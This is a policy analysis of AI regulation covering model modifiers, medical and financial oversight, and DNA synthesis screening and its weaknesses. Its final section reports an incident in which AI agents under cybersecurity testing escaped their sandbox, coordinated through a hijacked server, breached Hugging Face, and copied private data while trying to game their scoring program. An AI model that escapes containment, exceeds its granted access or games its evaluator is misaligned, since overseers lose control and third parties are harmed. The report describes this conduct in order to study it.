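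These are good reasons not to regulate every modifier, but they do not show that a compute threshold picks out the right ones. A company that spends $4 million making a model better at Portuguese may become a provider under EU law, while someone who spends $3,000 removing safeguards and posts the result for anyone to download probably does not. Compute is similarly weak as a guide to how dangerous specialised biological models are. A rule based on the kind of change would fit the risk better but be harder to enforce, because regulators would have to find and test the modified model.

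### Licences, hosting platforms and liability

A licence can forbid harmful uses and require modifiers to pass the same terms on to their own users. Zhipu imposed no such limits on GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu gave vetted security partners two weeks to evaluate the model, then published the weights under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that allows almost any use or modification. The delay gave defenders a little time to prepare, but Zhipu had no control once it ended. Even a strict licence mainly restrains companies that want to obey it, because the developer has to discover a breach and then sue. The House report notes that some newer Chinese licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. The developer would then at least know who those users are.

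Hosting platforms are better placed to act quickly. A site such as Hugging Face can require uploaders to name the original model, ask users to identify themselves before downloading, and remove versions advertised as having no safeguards. Since many modifiers share their work through a few large sites, these measures could make dangerous versions harder to find. But a platform cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded or stop them from sharing those copies elsewhere. Staff may also have trouble recognising a dangerous version if the uploader describes it as something else.

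Ordinary liability law can apply even where no frontier law does. A hospital harmed in an attack that used a modified model could sue whoever modified it for negligence, and perhaps the original developer if the developer should have foreseen the change. New York's act leaves existing legal remedies in place, but it gives victims no new right to sue and allows a large developer to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. The hospital would have to find out which model the attacker used and who had changed it. A claim is more practical against a known company with assets, such as Airbnb, than against an anonymous person who removes safeguards and posts the weights.

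Legislators could also narrow the original developer's liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Under such a law, people harmed by a modified model might be able to sue only the modifier.

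## Regulators' own documents on general-purpose models in medicine and finance

A hospital or bank that uses a frontier model, modified or not, already has its own regulators. They often have stronger powers than the US state frontier laws provide, because they can keep a product off the market or withdraw a firm's licence. But whether sector law applies depends on how someone sells or uses the model. Medical device law applies to products with a medical purpose, professional rules apply to licensed people such as doctors, and financial supervision applies to authorised firms such as banks.

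A general-purpose model may meet none of these conditions. Suppose a man asks an ordinary chatbot about chest pain and then whether to cash in his pension. A doctor and a financial adviser would each owe him professional duties, but the chatbot's developer sells a tool for writing and research, has no medical licence and is not a financial firm.

### Intended use and medical devices

The US definition of a medical device depends on the maker's intent. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges that intent mainly from labels, advertising and other claims, though it can also consider how a company designs and distributes the product. An app advertised for detecting skin cancer in photographs is therefore a device. A general chatbot may comment on the same photographs, but it is probably not a device if its developer advertises it as an all-purpose assistant and tells users not to rely on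 it for diagnosis.

Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists the exemption's four criteria. The maker must not intend the software to analyse medical images or certain signals. The maker must intend it to display or analyse medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

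The exemption does not cover software that advises patients. But a general chatbot needs no exemption if it is not a device, so its developer has a legal reason to avoid medical claims, even if the developer knows that many people ask it medical questions. Few people object to medical textbooks also falling outside device law, but a chatbot responds to one person's symptoms, and that person may treat the answer as a diagnosis.

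The FDA's recent documents leave this distinction in place. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers what makers should tell the agency about their data, testing and monitoring, but only for software that already counts as a device. On 6 January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on clinical decision support and on low-risk wellness products without asking for public comment. Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revisions as a way to promote innovation in AI, but Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that neither document specifically mentions AI. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concludes that the decision-support guidance is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. Wellness products must still avoid marketing claims that imply diagnosis or treatment, according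 to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*.

Companies that build medical products on general models may have more trouble with the FDA's guidance than the models' developers do. The agency recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, so that a doctor can understand the basis for a recommendation (Katten, *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*). A company that adapts another developer's model can describe its own tests but may know little about the model's training data. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* advises makers of products based on large language models to consider whether doctors could really review a recommendation independently without access to that data. A specialised hospital product could therefore need FDA clearance while the general chatbot built on the same model does not.

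### Utah's trial of AI prescriptions

State law largely determines who may prescribe medicine. In October 2026, Utah allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne under a one-year pilot (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications, but a first prescription also requires judging what condition the patient has.

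*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which human review decreases in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

These numbers are too small to detect rare mistakes reliably. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 200, it would have a 61 percent chance of getting through the first 100 patients without one, and an 8 percent chance of getting through all 500. That may be acceptable for acne creams but is much harder to justify for drugs that can kill a patient at the wrong dose. After the first 100 patients, review also comes too late for a physician to prevent a bad prescription, though the physician can still correct it.

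The pilot sets clear limits for one product and makes its company answerable to the state. It does not apply to a general chatbot that recommends an acne cream, and it does not settle whether Nolla's software is a device under federal law, which a state cannot waive. Utah also approved a service rather than an underlying model. If a service like this relied on another company's model, an update to that model after the 500th patient could change the service's prescriptions when physicians were checking only a sample of them.

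### Supervising a model through the bank that buys it

Financial supervisors can avoid having to decide what a model is for by holding the bank responsible for whatever it uses. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a joint paper by four British regulators, explains that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has no specific requirements for AI. If a bank's AI agent gives advice or prices a loan, the bank must still comply with existing rules such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for customers.

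The supervisor then has a firm it can question and penalise, but the firm may not know much about the model. In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms considered most important, up from 35 percent in 2024. Only 24 percent of respondents had deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77 percent for systems they had built themselves (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Most (81 percent) relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. About 100 firms completed the survey, and they assessed themselves, so the figures are only a rough guide.

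When a supervisor asks a bank how its model behaves, the bank may therefore just repeat what the supplier told it. The bank could negotiate for more information or advance notice of updates, but a small lender has little bargaining power with a large developer.

Regulators who supervise banks one at a time can also miss risks that the banks share. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, gives the example of a faulty update that causes several institutions to miscalculate risk at once. It also describes a simulation by Wharton School researchers in which trading programs that never communicated gradually began to manipulate prices by responding to each other's trades. In such a case, each bank might find nothing wrong with its own program.

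### Powers over critical suppliers

The UK and the EU have both created more direct powers over suppliers that many financial firms depend on. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can then set and enforce rules for it and gather information, according to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024). Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists scenario tests, incident reports, self-assessments and reviews by outside experts among the possible requirements.

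The EU's equivalent is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Its overseers can inspect a critical technology supplier, but they mostly issue recommendations, which the supplier can decline if it explains why.

| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates suppliers | The Treasury, generally on the regulators' recommendation | The three European financial supervisory authorities |
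| What overseers can do | Set binding rules, demand information and order expert reviews | Demand information, inspect suppliers and make recommendations |
| Strongest measures | Restrict or ban the supplier's services to financial firms | Daily penalties for refusing to cooperate; national authorities can make firms stop using the supplier |
| Designations | Nine by 17 November 2026 | 19 on the first list, in November 2025 |
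| Specialist AI developers designated | None | None on the first list |

In July 2026, the UK Treasury designated its first four critical third parties, which were companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. It added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but the Treasury designated them as cloud providers.

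Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Treasury in January to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, replied in April that an AI supplier could qualify for designation if a failure of its services threatened financial stability. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see". The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had found that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that would create a systemic risk, though it expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly. The later survey gives that finding some support, since only 2 percent of respondents gave AI agents a high degree of autonomy, although 80 percent had deployed them.

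Designating an AI developer as a critical third party would address only some of the risks. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that the regulators oversee only the resilience of the supplier's services to British financial firms. This oversight suits a sudden loss of service, such as the shutdown of Fable and Mythos in June 2026. It is less suited to a model that runs without interruption but gives bad advice to customers of twenty banks, and it would not let the regulators restrict a model on the grounds that it could help someone build a weapon.

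### Where British regulators see their remits meet

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) published the joint paper on 31 March 2026. The forum's members are the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom. The paper is useful evidence of how regulators understand their own powers, though it is not a statement of policy.

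Its main example is a large retailer whose AI agent recommends products, answers complaints, arranges deliveries and issues refunds. The ICO might examine how the agent uses customers' data and whether it makes significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement. If the agent recommended store credit or insurance, the FCA's rules could apply. If it searched several websites to compare prices, it might count as a search service under the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces. The CMA could investigate unfair contract terms, or whether the agent had colluded with competitors' agents on prices.

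The four regulators agree that existing law covers AI agents and that a company remains responsible for complying when an agent acts on its behalf. But most of their powers under that law depend on what a retailer's agent does, rather than on what the underlying model could do elsewhere. Respondents to the forum's call for views asked regulators to consider the responsibilities of model and agent developers, including for fraud. The paper leaves out broader societal and environmental risks because they fall outside the regulators' remits.

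The DRCF also acknowledges that responsibility may become harder to establish when many agents interact. A mistake by one agent can spread to others, and a customer who loses money may not know which company to complain to. In an April blog post, the forum went further and warned that the challenges of agentic AI were outpacing existing oversight, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). These concerns are compatible with the view that existing law covers agents, because a regulator can have a suitable rule and still be unable to work out who broke it.

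### Whether sector regulators are enough

The argument for relying on sector regulators is that harm occurs when someone uses a model, and the risks differ from one use to another. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that a model's children's stories may be unsuitable for children, its legal documents may contain invented facts, and its code may have security flaws. These uses share little except the model's technical properties, such as its size and training compute, which are poor guides to any of these harms. Rules for the model itself therefore tend to cover many uses in little depth.

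Testing has the same difficulty. An evaluator can check whether a system built to predict loan defaults does so accurately, but a general model has no single task to check. Its benchmark scores may also be a poor guide to how it will perform in a particular hospital, though a medical regulator at least knows which patients and outcomes to examine.

This is a good argument for leaving most errors in use to sector regulators, but not flaws in a shared model. Suppose hidden instructions in a document can make a widely used model disclose confidential information. A hospital, a bank and a retailer might each report a leak to a different regulator. Each regulator could make the organisation it supervises restrict its use of the model, but might never learn of the other leaks. Sector regulators also generally have no power to inspect the model or make its developer fix it.

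Some authorities can deal with the developer more directly. The ICO covers the whole economy, so it can investigate a developer that processes personal data, though only on data protection grounds. The EU's AI Office can obtain access to a general-purpose model and order changes. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but depends on developers' cooperation. Breeden reports that the Bank of England works with the Institute on possible risks to financial stability.

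Wang and colleagues favour regulating uses, but they do not conclude that existing regulators can manage without new rules. They also want policymakers to consider the whole chain of events and organisations that leads to a harm, and they accept that responsibility is harder to assign when so many companies are involved. Their approach needs someone to supervise each use, but the man who asked a chatbot about his chest pain used the model directly, so there was no hospital or bank between him and its developer for a sector regulator to hold responsible.

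## Tests of DNA synthesis screening

Advice about a biological weapon is of little use without biological material. Anyone who wants to build a virus from a published genome needs physical DNA, and most laboratories that need DNA order it from a company. That company can check the order even if no frontier law covers the AI model used to plan it. The protection this gives depends on how well the screening software works and who has to use it.

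### From a model to a laboratory

AI developers make the first check. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed in mid-2025 that their advanced models often exceeded human experts in biology. These developers test for such abilities and can refuse dangerous requests, as long as the model stays on their own servers.

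Specialised biological models design proteins or stretches of DNA. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes designed proteins that help detect viruses or could treat infections, but warns that the same models could also produce new toxins. The models' developers often have no legal duty to check what users design.

The supplier makes the next check when someone orders DNA. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* describes the usual division of work, in which suppliers should detect and refuse suspicious orders and report them where appropriate, while governments investigate the people behind them. A laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser, which makes DNA on site, does not need a supplier, so any check has to be built into the machine.

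In the laboratory, researchers and their institutions become responsible. The US Federal Select Agent Program controls a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that the program also covers the complete genomes of some listed viruses. Anyone who makes or holds this DNA needs government authorisation. A federal policy of July 2026 on high-risk research is meant to hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting such work, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Someone who secretly built a listed virus outside any institution would break the select agent rules, but there would be no biosafety officer to notice.

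### How suppliers screen an order

Screening software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens, toxins and other sequences of concern. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes comparing both the DNA and the protein it encodes. Comparing proteins is useful because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. If the match is close enough, a person reviews the order.

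The supplier also checks who the customer is, whether the institution exists and whether the stated purpose makes sense. An order for part of a toxin gene may be reasonable from a vaccine laboratory but should raise questions if it comes from an accounting firm. Berman (2026) points out in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* that watchlists differ between countries and that a malicious customer may work at a legitimate institution.

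False alarms limit how strict the software can be. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports a test of BLAST, the standard program for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34 percent of results wrongly suggested a pathogen or toxin. Even with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, a supplier with 10,000 harmless orders a month would have to review 100 of them by hand, while a competitor that skips screening could ship at once.

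### AI-redesigned proteins

Comparison with known sequences has a weakness, because a protein's function depends largely on its shape, and proteins with quite different sequences can have similar shapes. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested whether AI design tools could exploit this weakness. The researchers used open-source AI to design more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four commercial screening systems, as heise online's *Study* reports. They worked entirely on computers and did not make the proteins.

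Thousands of variants got through, and *Red-teaming as an imperative* reports that some variants of every type of protein in the test evaded at least one of the systems. The researchers then worked with the industry on a fix. In a second trial, the updated software flagged 97 percent of those the team considered most dangerous among the 75,000 variants. The trade publication GlobalSpec notes that the remaining 3 percent went undetected, and that it is unclear how any of these proteins would behave in reality.

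The 3 percent is therefore the software's miss rate, not an attacker's chance of success. An attacker would need a variant that escapes detection and works, and a computer's prediction that a protein will fold correctly is only weak evidence that it will work. A later laboratory study used harmless proteins to examine whether variants can do both. According to a summary of the study in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), the design tools tested may not yet be good enough to produce proteins that keep their function and evade the updated software. The harmless proteins may behave differently from real toxins, which would be dangerous to test.

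The same 2026 paper also reports a test on fragments. A customer might order a gene in pieces, and a short piece gives the software less to compare. The team cut 5,505 sequences, mostly AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins, into about 700,000 fragments of 25 to 200 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. They did the same with 1,036 harmless designs to measure false alarms.

A DNA supplier's choice of screening software makes a considerable difference. Two of the four tools, without further changes, reliably detected the dangerous designs from fragments as short as 50 nucleotides. Of the other two, one missed many dangerous fragments and the other raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. At 50 nucleotides, the tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms.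 A perfect tool scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. In a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, a tool that misclassified 10 percent of each group would score 0.8, and one that misclassified 25 percent of each would score 0.5.

The test was easier than real screening in some ways. The team used only redesigned proteins that at least three of the four tools had already caught at full length, so the results provide little evidence about the designs that escaped screening in 2025. A tool also got credit for a whole protein if it flagged a single fragment, and it received all the fragments of that protein in one order. Several of the researchers work for companies that make DNA or screening software, but other researchers can check the work by requesting the sensitive data through IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva.

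Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve. Software that compares sequences will fail against a dangerous protein that resembles nothing in nature, and no tool that predicts function directly is ready for use. Current design models seem largely unable to make working proteins that different from natural ones. Whole viruses may be even harder to disguise. *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI-generated viruses that infect bacteria worked but were at least 93 percent similar to natural ones.

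### Orders split between suppliers

Good screening software does not help if the supplier ships the order anyway. With law enforcement's knowledge, Edison and colleagues ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus and of the toxin ricin from 38 suppliers. They used a pseudonym and the office address of an organisation with no laboratory. They disguised the fragments, but screening that followed US guidance should still have detected them.

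Of the 38 suppliers, 36 shipped legal fragments, and only one of these asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work. That supplier had noticed the ricin, but it sent the influenza fragments without comment. Some weeks later, after law enforcement was supposed to have spoken to the suppliers, the team placed undisguised influenza orders with eight American firms outside the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, and all eight shipped. The consortium's members have screened orders voluntarily for almost two decades.

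The test measured what suppliers did, so for most of them it can't show whether the software missed the fragments or staff saw the warning and shipped anyway. Several consortium members said afterwards that they had detected the sequences. They shipped because the fragments were legal and individually harmless, and because they would lose customers if they held up every such order. They also had no way to know what other suppliers had sent.

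The experiment does not show that an attack would have succeeded. The team did not build the virus, and used only harmless equivalents to confirm that the pieces would fit together. Producing an infectious virus is harder and requires a skilled person. Edison and colleagues also accept that the 1918 strain would probably not cause a pandemic today, because related modern strains have left people with some immunity. They still consider the risk unacceptable, since even a 10 percent chance of a new pandemic would mean several million deaths on average.

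In the layered defences that Landau had in mind, a dangerous case has to get past every layer, but a customer whom one DNA supplier refuses can try another. If ten suppliers each independently refuse 90 percent of suspicious orders, a customer who tries all ten has a 65 percent chance of finding one that ships. Adding suppliers therefore weakens the system unless they share information about refusals.

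*A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid* (Gemler, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a short fragment together with the rest of its order and with other orders, for example by how much of a dangerous gene they cover in total. This is mostly a software problem within one company, but doing it across companies would require competitors to share information about their customers' research, which many customers want to keep secret.

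### American rules since May 2025

The select agent rules cover complete sequences but not the fragments, so they do not solve this problem. Edison and colleagues think the US health secretary could extend the rules to fragments of the listed human viruses without new legislation. The government has so far relied mainly on its power as a funder of research.

In April 2024 the White House published a framework that required federally funded life scientists to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from suppliers that screen. Suppliers largely certified themselves. An executive order of 5 May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the framework, and the official page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said a new version would follow. The new version came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

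The new policy has more force. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the standards agency NIST will verify the screening services and the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides, verify customers, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that researchers who buy elsewhere can lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, and that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

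These duties take effect in phases until October 2027, and NIST's part depends on funding that Congress may not provide. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of *Science*'s coverage.

The policy also does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A supplier with both covered and private customers may screen them all, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI describes the policy's goal of extending screening to all orders as an aspiration with no enforcement.

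The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 29 January 2026, would cover the whole American market. It would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* lists audits and civil penalties of up to $750,000. A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026)). Both bills were still pending in mid-November and will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January.

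| Case | Federal policy of November 2026, once in force | S. 3741, if Congress passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Federally funded laboratory | Must buy from an approved supplier | Its supplier must screen |
| Private laboratory, company or individual | No duty | Its supplier must screen |
| Supplier with only private customers | No duty | Must screen and undergo audits |
| New benchtop synthesiser | If the buyer has federal funding, the machine must refuse jobs that no verified service has authorised | Makers and distributors have screening duties |
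| Benchtop synthesiser already in use | No duty; the policy encourages trade-ins | No stated duty on owners |
| Order split between suppliers | Each supplier screens its own part; flagged orders go to federal authorities | Suppliers must support detection across companies |

Flagged orders will go to federal authorities, so investigators might notice a customer who tries several approved suppliers, but only if each supplier flags its part. Kevin Esvelt, a co-author of the split-order test, told *Science* that the 50-nucleotide minimum still allows people to order many small pieces from different companies. A lower minimum would produce more false alarms, because a very short sequence may occur in many harmless organisms. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warned that some ways of modifying a pathogen need no synthetic DNA from a supplier.

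Companies that would have to comply have asked for a binding law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed in June 2026 with leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The manufacturers have a commercial reason to support a law, because a general duty to screen would end the advantage of competitors that do not. AI developers would gain protection when their own safeguards fail, while other companies bear most of the cost. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, says industry support has contributed to the policy's momentum but also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

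### Rules outside the United States

The British government issued screening guidance on 8 October 2024, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The guidance recommends screening but does not legally require it. The EU and New Zealand have also proposed measures for systematic screening, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. Berman finds that most countries have no explicit screening requirement.

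France's rules on dangerous organisms cover certain DNA fragments of more than 500 nucleotides. In January 2026, Edison and colleagues described France as the only country with such controls. The fragments in their test were shorter, so the French rule would not have covered them, but it did change suppliers' behaviour. After the rule became widely known in 2024, more of the suppliers that serve French researchers adopted screening software, including companies that had earlier turned down free tools. This is evidence that a legal duty can achieve what voluntary appeals did not, although it comes from advocates of such duties.

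In most countries, export control is the main way to penalise a supplier. A company may need a licence to send dangerous DNA abroad, but the same law does not restrict domestic sales. Export control also seems to do little to stop exports of fragments, since most of the foreign suppliers in the split-order test were in countries that have agreed to control exports of ricin and 1918 influenza. Edison and colleagues suggest that the wording of the controls may leave it unclear whether they cover fragments. Their test did not include Chinese suppliers, which have an estimated 40 percent of the world market.

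### Biological models below the compute thresholds

If screening becomes less reliable as protein design improves, checks on the design models become more important. The frontier laws do little to ensure these checks, because they apply to general-purpose models above a certain level of training compute, and a specialised biological model may meet neither condition.

Such a model does not have to learn languages, history or programming, so it can be highly capable in its field after far less training. Suppose a developer trains a protein model with 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, each representing one building block of a protein. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, this takes 6 × 10^23 operations. That is less than a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. It exceeds the EU's 10^23 threshold for basic duties,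 but those duties concern general-purpose models, and a model that only designs proteins would hardly count as one. For the same reason, the AI Office could not easily use its power to designate smaller models.

Lowering the threshold would therefore not be enough, because the law would also have to drop or change the condition that a model be general-purpose. The law would then apply to many academic groups whose models help to develop medicines. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats biological AI tools separately from general-purpose models, which makes sense because the two have little in common beyond the possible harm.

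Open publication of design tools widens the gap. The *Science* test used open-source tools, so no company could have refused the requests or noticed an unusual pattern of use. When someone designs a protein with such a tool, the DNA supplier may be the first to check anything.

### Export controls and biological safety tests

General-purpose models do undergo biological testing, but export law may hinder it. Many leading biosecurity experts are not American, and the *Science* paper had authors at institutions in the United States, Britain and Switzerland. Under the deemed-export rule, an American developer may be exporting technology to Canada if it shows a Canadian colleague in San Francisco a model's unpublished answers about producing a controlled toxin.

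Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this deters thorough testing. A licence can take a month or more, but developers try to finish their evaluations within weeks. A company can delay its release, use only American testers and lose expertise, or proceed without a licence and risk penalties. Americans face some uncertainty too, because another rule forbids them to help develop biological weapons anywhere. Bloomfield and colleagues believe that good-faith testing does not violate this rule, but note that the Bureau of Industry and Security has not said so explicitly.

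The obstacle is smaller for some testers. The Commerce Department's rules require no licence for sharing certain biological technology with nationals of the 43 members of the Australia Group, an export control arrangement that includes most US allies. The State Department's stricter rules on military technology make no such exception for biological agents, so a British expert who tests whether a model can help turn anthrax into a weapon may need approval. Both departments can issue authorisations that last several years, which would help a company with a stable team of testers but not one that needs a new specialist at short notice.

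Bloomfield and colleagues rely mostly on legal analysis and hypothetical cases, and do not document any case of a developer cancelling a test. Their best evidence that the problem occurs in practice is OpenAI's submission to the White House of 27 October 2025, which listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". The company asked for a general authorisation to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licences. OpenAI gains from lighter regulation, but the conflict it describes follows from the text of the rules.

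The June 2026 order against Anthropic caused a more severe version of the problem, because its ban on unlicensed foreign access also applied to foreign experts who might have tested the models' safeguards.

Developers may be liable under export law for a released model's answers, which also gives them a reason to test for controlled information before release. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to keep the controls on released models but create a narrow exception for approved organisations that test with foreign specialists, under conditions such as staff screening, record-keeping and audits.

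## Incident evidence: the 2026 test escapes and the reporting laws

Safety tests are themselves risky because developers often have to switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Several laws require developers to report the most serious incidents, but a California official concluded that this one did not qualify.

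### How the agents got out

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI names two models that took part: GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents.

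The trouble began during training two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent that needed online documents for its task tried to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages. It failed, but by 13 May agents were leaving each other messages on that server, and on 26 May some of them got online. An internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server to communicate, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test.

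The agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July. Staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The managers responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant the message board was.

On 8 July, agents set up a new message board by a different method and reached the internet again. Over the next few days, they used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, together with flaws in the site's systems, to gain more access. By 13 July they had administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's servers and had copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face found that the agents had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

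METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and the research organisation Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Errors in the test had made many of these agents' tasks impossible to complete. The agents were looking for a way to trick the program that scored them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. According to Greenblatt's shorter summary (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for only about 5 percent of the activity.

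These are the best figures available, though the investigators worked under tight limits. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the period they could examine and could redact non-public information beyond the scope and terms of their work. They had too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their remit did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards and response were.

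### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and had reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, an alert at OpenAI revealed unusual activity in the company's research systems, which agents had also compromised by then. While looking into the alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July the two companies compared their evidence and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

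The Attorney General of California later gave a different account, in which OpenAI said it had learned from Hugging Face of its loss of control. The difference matters because deadlines in reporting laws usually run from when a developer discovers an incident. If a developer's monitoring is poor, the reporting period may start late or never.

### The states' definition of a critical safety incident

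California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state frontier laws in force in July. But New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out, so the same questions will arise there from January 2027. The definition has four categories:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
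- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, meaning death or serious injury for more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

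"Loss of control" describes the Hugging Face incident well, but the law covers loss of control only if someone is hurt. Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The incident could therefore qualify only under the deception category, and it would have to meet all of that category's conditions.

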